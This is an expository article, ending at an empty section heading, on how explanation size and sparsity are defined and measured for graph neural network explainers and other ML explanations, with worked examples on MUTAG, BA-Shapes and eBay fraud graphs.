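# Explanation size and sparsity: how to measure whether an explanation is short enough to read

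## What explanation size and sparsity measure

Machine-learning models usually produce outputs without explaining them. An *explainer* is a method for explaining a model's output on a given input, often by picking out the parts of the input that mattered. A good explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drives the model, and short enough for a person to use. The two main measures of shortness are *explanation size*, which is the number of parts the explainer picked, and *sparsity*, which is the share of the input it left out.

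A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. MUTAG, a common test set, contains molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of GNN explainers, lists 188 molecules in MUTAG, with about 18 atoms and 20 bonds each on average. Chemists already know some of the structures that can make a molecule mutagenic, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives carbon rings and NO₂ groups as examples.

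Suppose a GNN labels a molecule with 20 bonds as mutagenic, and an explainer returns three of them: the two bonds inside an NO₂ group and the bond that connects the group to the rest of the molecule. A chemist can check that at a glance. The explanation has size 3 and sparsity 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

### Elements, masks and kinds of explanation

An *explanation element* is a unit that an explanation selects. Here the elements are bonds, but they could also be atoms, words, regions of an image, concepts or the conditions in a rule. The choice affects both size and sparsity, so a size means little without its unit. If the elements here were atoms, the same piece of the molecule would have size 4 and sparsity 0.78, because the three bonds touch four of the molecule's 18 atoms.

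Many explainers first return a *soft mask*, which gives every element an importance score, often between 0 and 1. A *hard mask* marks each element as in or out. To turn a soft mask into a hard one, someone has to choose a score threshold or how many of the highest-scoring elements to keep, and the size of the explanation depends on that choice. In the paper that introduces the GNN explainer *ZORRO*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) argue for hard masks, saying that people find soft ones difficult to understand. Yuan and colleagues warn that multiplying an input by a fractional score can produce a value with a different meaning, so that the mask itself alters the prediction it should explain.

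The three-bond example is a *factual* explanation, one that shows which part of the input supports the prediction. Kosan and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest subgraph, measured in edges, for which the model makes the same prediction as for the whole graph. A *counterfactual* explanation is a set of changes to the input that alters the output, such as removing two bonds to turn "mutagenic" into "not mutagenic". The aim is again to find the smallest set, usually measured by the number of edges changed. Both definitions minimise an absolute count, and researchers use the ratio only when they report results.

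A further term matters when the GNN classifies single nodes rather than whole graphs, for example the members of a social network. In each layer of a GNN, a node takes in information from its direct neighbours. After three layers it has information from nodes up to three steps away, and nothing beyond that can affect its prediction. This neighbourhood is the node's *computation graph*. (Kosan and colleagues call it the inference subgraph.)

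### Why faithfulness is not enough

There are two standard tests of faithfulness. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the explanation's three bonds, deletes the other seventeen, and checks whether the model still predicts "mutagenic". The *necessity* test removes only the three bonds and checks whether the prediction changes, as it should if those bonds mattered. Kosan and colleagues score each test as the fraction of graphs that pass. Yuan and colleagues also track the drop in the predicted probability, which picks up smaller effects. They call the drop Fidelity− when only the explanation remains (lower is better) and Fidelity+ when the explanation is removed (higher is better).

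One of their comparisons uses BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The sparsity is 0.7, so each explanation contains about 30 per cent of the molecule. Removing the part that the explainer SubgraphX chose lowered the predicted probability by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.12 for removing a random part.

Neither test stops an explainer from returning too much. If it returns all twenty bonds, the model receives the same input as before, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test perfectly, but the chemist learns nothing from it. Funke and colleagues write that "the entire input is a valid explanation". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the same point about a heat map that highlights a whole image. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, therefore checks how concise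 an explanation is as well as how faithful.

An explanation can be very short and pass a sufficiency test without explaining anything. Funke and colleagues describe a toy model that adds up one number from each of four nodes and outputs class 1 if the sum is zero or more. If an explanation selects no nodes, and the test sets everything outside the explanation to zero, the sum is zero and the model outputs class 1. The empty explanation, the shortest possible, therefore passes. Funke and colleagues instead fill the unselected part with random values, which exposes explanations that passed only because of the particular filler. The example also shows why a small size means little without a faithfulness score.

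### The two formulas

Write *S* for the set of selected elements and *M* for the set of all elements that the explainer could have selected. Then:

Size = |*S*|

Sparsity = 1 − |*S*| / |*M*|

Yuan and colleagues average the second quantity over a dataset of *N* inputs:

Average sparsity = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − |*S*ᵢ| / |*M*ᵢ|)

For a single input, the choice between size and sparsity hardly matters, because a smaller explanation always has higher sparsity and either number can be calculated from the other if |*M*| is known. But when results are averaged over several inputs, the same average sparsity can correspond to different average sizes. Suppose one molecule has 10 bonds and another has 30. If an explainer returns three bonds for each, the sparsities are 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8. If it returns one bond for the small molecule and nine for the large one, the sparsities are 0.9 and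 0.7, and the average is still 0.8, but the mean size rises from three bonds to five. So readers can't work out from an average sparsity how many elements a typical explanation contains, even if they know the average size of the inputs.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of denominator. When a GNN classifies single nodes, *M* could be the size of the computation graph or of the entire graph. BA-Shapes, an artificial test graph, has 4,100 edges by Kosan and colleagues' count. Suppose an explanation of one node's label has six edges and the node's computation graph has 60. The explanation's size is six whichever graph is used, but its sparsity is 0.90 against the computation graph and 0.9985 against the full graph, most of which could never have affected the prediction.

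### Where the ratio came from

Yuan and colleagues took the ratio from *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), which adapted several explainers for image models to graphs. Pope and colleagues measured sparsity because nobody can inspect every node of a large graph by hand. But their ratio divides by the size of the graph, so a fixed value allows longer explanations on larger graphs and doesn't limit how much a person has to read.

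Their version also differs from the later one in how it counts nodes. They ran the explainer once for each of two classes, turned each set of scores into a hard mask, and counted every node that appeared in either mask. In their example, a molecule from BBBP has 29 atoms, excluding hydrogens. The two masks together contain 14 of them, so the sparsity is 1 − 14/29, or about 0.52.

Measured sparsity can be much lower when the masks for both classes are counted together than when each is counted separately. For Grad-CAM, an explainer that uses gradients to score nodes, Pope and colleagues report an average sparsity of only about 6 per cent on BBBP, which means the two masks together cover about 94 per cent of a molecule's atoms. They also report that the two masks had almost no atoms in common, so the average mask covers about 47 per cent. Yuan and colleagues' formula, which looks at one explanation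 at a time, would therefore give an average sparsity of about 53 per cent over the two classes.

### One word, several quantities

*ZORRO* uses three definitions of sparsity. Its introduction defines sparsity as the number of non-zero elements in the explanation, which is the explanation's size. Its formal definition is the number of bits needed to encode the explanation divided by the number needed to encode the input. For comparisons, it uses the entropy of the importance scores, which measures how widely the scores spread, and *BAGEL* does the same. All three numbers go down as an explanation gets shorter, so a sparser explanation has a lower sparsity.

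*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations of language models are equally good for texts about men and about women. Its summary of metrics describes sparsity as the number of features (here, words) whose importance exceeds a threshold, but the formula in its appendix divides that number by the total number of features, giving a share. The paper treats low values as better, except zero, because zero means that no word's importance exceeded the threshold.

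Some papers describe sparsity inconsistently within a page. Yuan and colleagues define it in words as the fraction of features the explainer selected, but their formula gives the fraction it did not select. *Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024) describes sparsity as the proportion of the explanation to the original graph, but then associates low sparsity with explanations closer to the full input, which is true only if sparsity means the proportion left out. *EiG-Search* (2024), by contrast, uses one minus the selected share of nodes or edges, though it expresses doubt that any fixed sparsity can give the right explanation size for every graph.

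Here is what the competing definitions give for the same explanation, three equally important bonds out of twenty.

| Source | What "sparsity" means | Value | If the explanation gets shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, formula | Share left out | 0.85 | Rises |
| Funke and colleagues, introduction | Number of non-zero elements | 3 | Falls |
| Funke and colleagues, comparisons; *BAGEL* | Entropy of the scores (natural logarithm) | 1.10 | Falls |
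| Dhaini and colleagues, appendix | Share above a threshold | 0.15 | Falls |

The quantities in the first and last rows are the easiest to confuse, since both run from 0 to 1. Someone who reads "sparsity 0.15" without a formula can't tell whether the explainer kept 15 per cent of the input or 85 per cent.

### Counting size for other kinds of explanation

The large reviews of the field distinguish a count from a ratio but put both in the same category. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers and sorted the papers' evaluation methods under twelve properties of a good explanation. One property is compactness, which they tie to the limits of human cognition. Its main entry is "Total size (absolute) or sparsity (relative)". The terms are correct, but a paper listed under that entry may have measured either one.

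Dembinsky and colleagues covered 362 publications and merged their metrics into 41 groups. The group for explanation size draws on 51 publications, which makes it the third largest. It too has room for both quantities, and lists Pope and colleagues' ratio as size "normalised" by the dimensions of the input. The group is most useful for its inventory of what people count:

- For importance scores on input features, the count is the number of non-zero scores or the number above a threshold. Some authors trace a curve over many thresholds, or avoid thresholds with statistics such as entropy.
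- For a simple model that stands in for the complex one, it depends on the form. Researchers measure a decision tree by its depth, nodes or leaves, and a rule set by the number of rules or the number of conditions in each rule.
- For concepts, such as "striped" in an image, one can count those above a relevance threshold. Dembinsky and colleagues offer this as a possibility and note that it is not common in the literature.
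- For explanations in ordinary language, the number of words or sentences will do.
- For explanations that consist of examples, the size is the number of examples.

Most of these counts have no natural denominator, because prose explanations and rule sets are not selected from a fixed stock of words or rules. Size can still be measured in such cases, but sparsity mostly cannot. Counts of different units are not comparable, since three rules with six conditions each are much more to read than three words.

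The last item of the list doesn't suit counterfactuals well. Dembinsky and colleagues class them as examples, so a single counterfactual would have size 1 however much it alters the input. Nauta and colleagues have a separate entry, counterfactual compactness, for how much has to change. The number of changes is the better measure of size here because the reader has to take in each one. If removing two of the twenty bonds flips the prediction, the explanation has size 2. Kosan and colleagues also report a sparsity for counterfactuals, the share of the original edges that survive, and prefer values close to 1. In this example, 18 of the 20 bonds survive, so the sparsity is 0.90.

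## Why equal sparsity means more to read on a larger input

In a molecule with 20 bonds, an explanation with a sparsity of 0.90 contains two bonds. In a graph with 1,000 edges, an explanation with the same sparsity contains 100. This follows from rearranging the formula for sparsity. With *n* for the number of available elements and *s* for the sparsity,

|*S*| = (1 − *s*) × *n*

At a fixed sparsity, the size of an explanation is proportional to the size of the input. A graph with twice as many edges gets an explanation with twice as many edges, even if the model's prediction depends on the same small part of both graphs.

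Researchers test GNN explainers on datasets whose graphs differ so much in size that the same sparsity can leave far more to read in one dataset than in another. Kosan and colleagues list the number of graphs and the total number of edges in each of their datasets, so we can calculate the average number of edges per graph. The table below shows how many edges an explanation of a graph of that average size contains at a sparsity of 0.90. The last column gives the sparsity of an explanation with ten edges.

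| Dataset | Graphs | Total edges | Edges per graph | Edges kept at sparsity 0.90 | Sparsity if ten edges are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 3,721 | 20 | 2 | 0.49 |
| PROTEINS (proteins) | 1,113 | 81,044 | 73 | 7 | 0.86 |
| IMDB-B (networks of film actors) | 1,000 | 96,531 | 97 | 10 | 0.90 |
| REDDIT-B (online discussions) | 2,000 | 995,508 | 498 | 50 | 0.98 |
| DD (proteins) | 1,178 | 843,046 | 716 | 72 | 0.99 |

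The 72 edges for an average DD graph are more than three times as many as an entire MUTAG molecule has.

Choosing a stricter sparsity doesn't help, because it leaves small graphs with less than one edge. At 0.986, the explanation keeps ten edges of the average DD graph but only about a quarter of an edge of the average MUTAG molecule. The same problem occurs even at 0.90 in Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences converted to graphs. Its graphs have about nine edges on average, so the explainer can keep at most 0.9 of an edge. It has to return one edge or none, and one edge out of nine gives a sparsity of 0.89, just below the target.

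### The argument for a fixed limit

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) argued in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating GNN explainers, that the limit on an explanation's size should not depend on the graph. They wanted to compare twelve explainers that return explanations of different sizes by default. Most papers had handled such differences by fixing a sparsity. Amara and colleagues instead kept the *k* highest-scoring edges (the *top-k* rule), because this caps the number of edges whatever the size of the graph. Their reason was that "human-intelligible explanations cannot exceed a certain number of graph entities". This limit depends on how much a reader can take in, which doesn't increase with the size of the graph.

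Amara and colleagues worked with eBay's risk team to explain why a GNN had labelled certain transactions as fraudulent. The graph has 1,225,808 edges, which connect each transaction to the buyer account, payment token, email address, IP address and shipping address it used. According to Amara and colleagues, a transaction is more likely to be fraudulent if its payment token has already appeared in a proven fraud. Explaining this takes only two edges, one from the suspicious transaction to the token and one from the token to the earlier fraud, however many unrelated purchases eBay adds to the graph. Amara and colleagues allowed ten edges per explanation, whereas a sparsity of 0.90, measured against the whole graph, would allow 122,581.

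Amara and colleagues assert that readers have a limit but give no evidence for it. They call ten edges a "decent size" and also write that no size is "good" in general. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact limit. Whether people can use seven edges or forty, a fixed sparsity that gives them two on one dataset and 72 on another will exceed the limit or leave most of it unused. Fixed sparsity could measure readability only if people could take in more edges in proportion to the size of the graph, which seems very unlikely.

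A fixed sparsity can also be too strict and too loose for the same correct answer. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), a paper on counterfactual explanations, gives figures for two artificial test graphs whose makers planted small patterns in them. In Tree-Cycles the pattern is a ring with six edges, and the average node's computation graph has 19 edges. In BA-Shapes the pattern is a house shape, also with six edges, but the average computation graph has 1,106. A sparsity of 0.90 would allow about two edges on Tree-Cycles, too few to show the ring. On BA-Shapes it would allow about 111, at least 105 of them outside the house. A limit of six edges would fit both. (Amara and colleagues warn that a GNN may not actually rely on the pattern that people planted, so six edges may not be the right explanation of the model. The planted answer is still the one that many papers score explainers against.)

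One reasonable objection is that larger graphs might need longer explanations. Kosan and colleagues found some support for this. In their necessity tests, removing explanations of one to ten edges changed the prediction less often on datasets with larger graphs, such as PROTEINS and IMDB-B. Graph size may not be the only cause, since the explainers weren't trained to find edges whose removal changes the prediction. But if no ten edges are enough to account for a prediction on a large graph, an explainer limited to ten edges will get a low faithfulness score. With a fixed sparsity, it can return 50 or 70 edges and score better, but a person may not be able to use an explanation that long. The possibility that larger graphs need longer explanations is a good reason to test several sizes.

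Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) tests how much an explainer's faithfulness varies across a range of sparsity levels. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) looks for the fewest changes that alter a prediction and reports their number. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) sets the goal that explanations should be "concise enough to be quickly assimilated", but measures it with ratios. One ratio, edge sparsity, is the number of edges that a counterfactual adds or removes, divided by the number in the original graph, so lower values are better. A value of 0.05 would mean one changed bond in an average MUTAG molecule but about 36 changed edges in an average DD graph, and only the first is likely to be quick to assimilate.

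### When size and sparsity disagree

For a single input and a fixed denominator, size and sparsity always rank explanations in the same order from shortest to longest. The rankings can differ when someone averages each measure over inputs of different sizes.

Take one graph with 20 edges and another with 1,000, and two explainers, A and B.

| | Edges kept out of 20 | Edges kept out of 1,000 | Mean sparsity | Mean size |
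|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 2 (sparsity 0.90) | 100 (sparsity 0.90) | 0.90 | 51 |
| Explainer B | 8 (sparsity 0.60) | 10 (sparsity 0.99) | 0.795 | 9 |

Explainer A is more concise by mean sparsity, but B is much more concise by mean size. A person would have to look at 102 edges to read both of A's explanations, compared with 18 for B's.

This happens because one extra edge lowers the sparsity by 1/20 in the small graph but by only 1/1,000 in the large one. An explainer can therefore drop one edge from its explanation of the small graph, add 50 to its explanation of the large one, and keep the same mean sparsity. A keeps six fewer edges than B on the small graph, which would offset 300 extra edges on the large one. It keeps only 90 extra, so its mean sparsity is higher.

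A reversal like this can happen only if the inputs differ in size, because otherwise every edge has the same weight. Each explainer must also give the shorter explanation on at least one input. If B's explanations were never longer than A's, and sometimes shorter, B would have both the smaller mean size and the higher mean sparsity.

The order of dividing and averaging also matters. If we add up the edges across inputs before dividing, A keeps 102 of 1,020 edges, a sparsity of 0.90, and B keeps 18, a sparsity of 0.98. B is now ahead. This pooled sparsity always ranks the explainers in the same order as mean size, because both have the same denominator. Papers that follow the usual formula average the separate ratios instead, so their sparsity can disagree with mean size.

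Mean size also has a weakness, since A's mean of 51 edges is far from the size of either of its explanations, which have 2 and 100 edges. B keeps 40 per cent of the small graph, which might bother someone who cares more about how selective an explainer is than about how much there is to read.

*CF-GNNExplainer* reports both size and sparsity for explanations that change a node's predicted label by deleting edges from its computation graph. Size is the number of edges deleted. One simple baseline deletes every edge in the node's immediate neighbourhood. It deleted an average of 2.11 edges on Tree-Cycles, with a sparsity of 0.89, and 10.56 on BA-Shapes, with a sparsity of 0.97. The BA-Shapes explanations were five times as long despite their higher sparsity, so comparing sparsity alone would make them look shorter. The paper's own explainer also deleted slightly more edges on BA-Shapes than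 on Tree-Cycles, 2.39 compared with 2.09, while its sparsity rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

Even within one dataset, explanations of the same size can differ widely in sparsity, as two other baselines show. One deletes edges at random and keeps the smallest deletion that changes the label. The other keeps the node's immediate neighbourhood and deletes everything else. On BA-Shapes they deleted almost the same number of edges on average, 503 and 504, but their sparsities were 0.58 and 0.05, most likely because the averages cover different nodes. The random method changed the label of every node, while the neighbourhood method succeeded for only 40 per cent of them. The neighbourhood method's figures imply computation graphs of roughly 530 edges, about half the average for the dataset. So both methods produced explanations that were equally long and of no use to a reader, and the large gap in sparsity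 mostly reflects the size of the graphs they came from.

### How the denominator changes the result

For explanations of single nodes, the choice of denominator can affect sparsity more than the choice of explainer. Suppose an explanation of a suspicious eBay transaction has 100 edges and the transaction's computation graph has 500. The sparsity is 0.80 measured against the computation graph and 0.9999 measured against the whole eBay graph, which has 1,225,808 edges. The second figure looks much better, but an investigator has the same 100 edges to read in both cases.

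The computation graph is the more defensible denominator, since edges outside it can't affect the prediction. But it depends on the model as well as the data. If a node has ten neighbours, each of those has ten more, and so on without any overlap, a GNN with two layers has a computation graph of 110 edges, and one with three layers has 1,110. An explanation with ten edges has a sparsity of 0.91 for the first model and 0.99 for the second, so adding a layer makes the explainer look more concise without changing its output.

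A graph's reported edge count depends on whether each edge is counted once or twice. Dataset tables give 4,100 edges for BA-Shapes. *CF-GNNExplainer* also reports that the graph has 700 nodes with an average of 5.87 edges each, which comes to only about 2,055 edges because each edge joins two nodes. The larger figure must count each edge twice, once in each direction. If someone counts an explanation's edges once but divides by a total that counts them twice, the selected share comes out at half its true value. An explanation's size can be ambiguous for the same reason, since ten directed edges may be only five connections, but stating the unit fixes this.

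Other denominators are possible too. *GIN-Graph* (2025) generates model-level explanations, which are small graphs that show what a GNN associates with a whole class. Such a graph isn't part of any particular input, so there is no single input to divide by. The paper uses the average number of nodes in the dataset instead:

Granularity = 1 − min(1, *b* / *a*)

Here *b* is the number of nodes in the explanation and *a* is the average number of nodes per graph in the dataset. An NO₂ group, which has three atoms, has a granularity of 0.83 in MUTAG, where the average molecule has about 18 atoms. A three-node pattern in DD, where the average graph has about 284 nodes, would score 0.99. Within a single dataset *a* is constant, so granularity and size give the same order, except that every explanation larger than the average graph scores zero. *GIN-Graph* uses granularity to distinguish fine detail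 from overall structure. Comparing an explanation with a typical graph makes sense for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how much there is to read.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* uses three denominators in one evaluation because its counterfactuals can change the type of an atom or a bond as well as add and remove bonds. For example, it divides the number of changes to atoms by the number of atoms, and the number of added or removed bonds by the original number of bonds. In a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, changing one atom gives 0.056 and removing one bond gives 0.050, although each is one change to a reader.

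### Sparsity measures that rise with irrelevant elements

Replacing the computation graph with the whole graph raises the sparsity, because it adds a huge number of elements with no importance. Some researchers require any sparsity measure to increase in this way, though it might look like a flaw in the formula.

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, study explanations of models that classify time series, such as sound recordings and measurements of power use. They explain the same prediction in several forms, for example by scoring moments in time or by scoring frequencies, and prefer the form with the sparsest explanation. They list four properties that a sparsity measure should have. By the fourth, if two explanations are equally sparse in their non-zero parts, the one with more zeros must have the higher sparsity. Their own measure is

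Sparsity = ( Σ (1 − *E*ᵢ) / (*n* − 1) )^β

where *E*ᵢ is the importance of element *i*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is a constant above 1 that spreads the results out. For a hard mask that selects *k* elements, the part inside the brackets is (*n* − *k*) / (*n* − 1), which is almost the ordinary sparsity. Selecting two elements out of 100 gives 0.990 before the exponent, and selecting two out of 200 gives 0.995.

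Rezaei and Liu want this because they consider it more significant to pick two features out of a longer input. They object to entropy, the usual measure in their field, partly because it gives the same value whether the two features come from a short input or a long one. They also give an example where entropy is misleading. For one recording of an electrical device, the time version is twice as long as the frequency version and has many tiny non-zero scores. These add up, so the frequency explanation looks simpler by entropy (3.35 against 3.50). On their measure, the time explanation is clearly sparser (0.80 against 0.40), which matches how the two look when plotted. But the tiny scores are a separate problem from input length, and a threshold that removed them would help without making the result depend on that length.

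The same requirement appears in signal processing. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six properties, several of which come from the study of inequality. They treat the numbers in a signal like people's wealth, and call the distribution sparse if a few of the numbers make up most of the total. One property, which they call "Babies", requires sparsity to rise when a zero is added, just as inequality rises when people with no wealth join a population. Four of the measures satisfy it.

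They also prove that "Babies" follows from three other properties:

- **Robin Hood:** moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one lowers the sparsity, provided that it doesn't make the poorer one the richer of the two.
- **Scaling:** multiplying everyone's wealth by the same number changes nothing.
- **Cloning:** adding an exact copy of the whole population changes nothing.

A small example shows how the proof works. Two people with one coin each form the population (1, 1). By cloning, three copies of it, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), are equally sparse. If the last two people give their coins to the other four in equal shares, the result is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). This transfer is Robin Hood in reverse, so it increases sparsity. Scaling the result to (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) leaves its sparsity unchanged, and this is two copies of (1, 1, 0), which is equally sparse by cloning. So adding a zero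 to (1, 1) makes it sparser.

Cloning is the important property here because it requires an explanation with three bonds out of 20 to have the same sparsity as one with six out of 40, although the second is twice as long. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, is the only one of the fifteen measures that satisfies all six properties. For a hard mask, it equals 1 − |*S*| / *n*, the formula that Yuan and colleagues use for GNN explanations.

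However, the number of non-zero elements, which is the explanation's size, doubles under cloning and stays the same when someone adds a zero. Hurley and Rickard describe ℓ⁰ in their text as the number of non-zero values, but for their comparison they define it as the number of zeros, so that higher means sparser. Their results can therefore give the opposite impression, because the number of zeros passes the "Babies" test, which the number of non-zero values would fail.

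These properties suit signal processing because the aim there is often to represent a whole signal efficiently. Storing a recording of 1,000 values with ten numbers saves more space than storing a recording of 20 values with ten numbers, so the zeros are a benefit. Hurley and Rickard also want a measure to settle on a stable value as more numbers are drawn from the same source, so that it describes the source rather than the length of the sample. Cloning captures that idea, but they call the property "somewhat controversial" and accept that it may not suit every application.

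Sparsity doesn't suit some applications, including judging how much a person has to read. Suppose a chemist has an explanation that consists of three bonds in a 20-bond molecule. If we attach a chain of 20 more bonds that has no effect on the prediction, and the explainer returns the same three bonds, sparsity rises from 0.85 to 0.925. The chemist still has three bonds to check, and they may be harder to find in the larger molecule.

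## When a ratio is the right measure

A ten-edge explanation is short, but if the graph has only 12 edges, the explainer has returned nearly everything and the reader learns little about what mattered. Only the ratio distinguishes this from picking ten edges out of 1,000, because the size is 10 in both cases, while the sparsity (the fraction of edges left out) is 0.17 for the smaller graph and 0.99 for the larger one.

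### Trivial explanations

*MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) searches for a short explanation of a molecule's label by ranking the edges and keeping the first, then the first two, and so on. The search stops when the GNN, run on only the kept edges, gives the original label with at least 80 per cent of its original confidence. The last candidate is always the whole molecule, which is certain to pass, so the search's success on every molecule in five datasets was guaranteed. The informative result is the share of edges kept, which averaged between 9 and 16 per cent.

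A high sparsity doesn't rule out a trivial explanation, though. Sarvmaili also removed every edge from 24 molecules in each dataset and ran them through three trained GNNs. Depending on the dataset, the edgeless molecules still passed the same sufficiency test in 49 to 92 per cent of cases, because the GNN could often predict the label from the atoms alone. An explanation with one edge out of 20, which has a sparsity of 0.95, may then pass the test even if that edge contributed nothing.

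The better check is to run the same tests on the whole input and on an almost empty one. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) uses a node's entire computation graph and the node by itself as reference points. For the ten edges, writing "10 of 12" gives readers the same warning as a sparsity of 0.17 and also tells them how much there is to read.

### What random guessing would score

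A score for finding a planted pattern means little unless we know what random guessing would achieve. Suppose *n* edges are available, *m* of them belong to the pattern, and an explainer picks *k* edges at random. On average:

Pattern edges found = *k* × *m* / *n*

Share of the pattern found = *k* / *n*

Share of the picks that are correct = *m* / *n*

Edges picked at random recover, on average, a share of the pattern equal to one minus the sparsity. In Tree-Cycles, where the average computation graph has 19 edges, six random edges would recover 32 per cent of the six-edge ring. In BA-Shapes, with 1,106 edges, they would recover about 0.5 per cent of the six-edge house. An explainer that finds three of the six pattern edges is therefore 1.6 times as good as chance on Tree-Cycles and 92 times as good on BA-Shapes, a difference that can't be calculated from the explanation's size alone.

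The same issue arises when researchers compare two explanations with each other. *ExplaiNE* (2019) explains why a model predicts a link between two nodes by listing the *K* existing neighbours that matter most. To check that a fast approximation gives the same lists as the exact method, the paper first works out how often two random lists would share *ℓ* neighbours if the node has *n*:

P(*ℓ* shared) = C(*K*, *ℓ*) × C(*n* − *K*, *K* − *ℓ*) / C(*n*, *K*)

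Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* is 3 and the node has four neighbours, two random lists always share at least two neighbours and are identical a quarter of the time. With 50 neighbours, they are identical once in 19,600 tries. *ExplaiNE* therefore breaks its results down by the number of neighbours.

Low overlap should also be compared with what chance would produce. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one explainer twice on the same credit decision, and the two lists of top three features had none in common. The dataset has 16 features, so two random lists of three would have none in common 51 per cent of the time. With eight features, that would happen only 18 per cent of the time.

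Some published explainers score close to chance. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested explanations of models that classify satellite and aerial images by land cover. One of their scores is the share of top-ranked pixels that lie within the class in question. On one dataset, five explainers scored between 0.43 and 0.48, and random maps scored 0.45. If a single class fills the image, every map scores a perfect 1. Random selection also did well in *GInX-Eval* (2023), which removes edges from graphs and measures how much worse a GNN then learns its task. On all but one of the datasets with a known answer, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones. The paper's explanation is partly that a random selection contains a few correct edges, and partly that other edges may be correlated with the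 correct ones.

Chance can also be higher than *k*/*n* if both selections share a simple habit. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that models and people highlight in a document, with a fifth of the sentences in each selection. Two random selections would overlap by about 20 per cent. Two of the language models overlapped by 62.3 per cent, but the paper attributes 42.0 points of that to position, because selectors that favour early, short sentences will agree whatever the text is about. It therefore reports

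Excess agreement = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / size of each selection

which comes to about 20 points for these two models. For highlighted passages rather than whole sentences, chance agreement also depends on how many passages there are and how long they are, according to *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024).

Anyone who reports an overlap score needs to report *n* as well as *k*. Sparsity alone isn't enough, because picking one edge out of ten and picking 100 out of 1,000 both give a sparsity of 0.90. But if the pattern has one edge in the small graph and 100 in the large one, a random guess has a 10 per cent chance of a perfect score on the small graph and almost none on the large one.

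### Predictions that need long explanations

The most serious objection to a fixed limit on size is that some predictions have no short explanation. Suppose a model reads 11 votes and outputs the majority, and all 11 are "yes". Call a set of votes sufficient if the output stays the same however the other votes change. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) calls such a set an abductive explanation if it contains nothing redundant. Five votes are not sufficient, because the other six could all switch to "no". Six are sufficient, because the other five cannot outvote them. With 1,001 "yes" votes, the smallest sufficient set has 501.

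A limit of ten would therefore penalise a perfect explainer on the larger vote. The count correctly shows that nobody can usefully read a list of 501 votes, but that doesn't mean the explainer did anything wrong. The sparsities of the two cases are much closer, at 0.45 and 0.50, so sparsity seems fairer to the explainer. But a sparsity of 0.50 doesn't mean the explainer did well, because an explainer that returned 501 votes would have the same sparsity even if the model had looked only at the first three.

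The result also depends on a strict definition of sufficiency. The usual test deletes everything outside the explanation, and a single "yes" vote passes it, because "yes" then wins by one vote to none. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference between the usual and strict definitions for graphs. If a model checks whether every node has at least one edge, one edge and its two endpoints alone give the answer "yes". But if the answer must stay "yes" however much of the rest of the graph we put back, the explanation needs enough edges to touch every node. Each edge touches two nodes, so the explanation for a graph with 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 edges.

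For some tasks, larger inputs don't need longer explanations. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a model only checks whether a pattern is present, the smallest subgraph that keeps a positive prediction is also sufficient in the strict sense, since adding more of the graph can't remove the pattern. The length of that explanation depends on the pattern, so showing an NO₂ group takes the same number of bonds in a small molecule as in a large one. Whether larger inputs need longer explanations therefore depends on what the model computes.

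The size of the smallest explanation can also depend on what the reader asks. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) derives formulas for the size of the smallest sufficient explanation of an election winner under several voting rules. The elements of these explanations are comparisons between pairs of candidates. Under the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win, the explanation must include almost every comparison when all the candidates tie. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) finds that explaining why a candidate lost usually takes fewer comparisons. The paper uses size as a proxy for simplicity and leaves the question of which explanations people prefer to future user studies.

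Sometimes the solution is a different kind of explanation. The single condition "at least 501 people voted yes" explains the result better than a list of 501 voters. Azzolin and colleagues tested this on random graphs with red and blue nodes, where the task is to predict the more common colour. They gave a GNN a second channel, a simple linear model that can express rules about node features. The combined model came to rely on the rule alone. Its accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent without the graph channel and fell to 50 per cent without the linear model. A subgraph can't express that rule concisely, whatever the limit on its size.

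### When the relevant part fills the input

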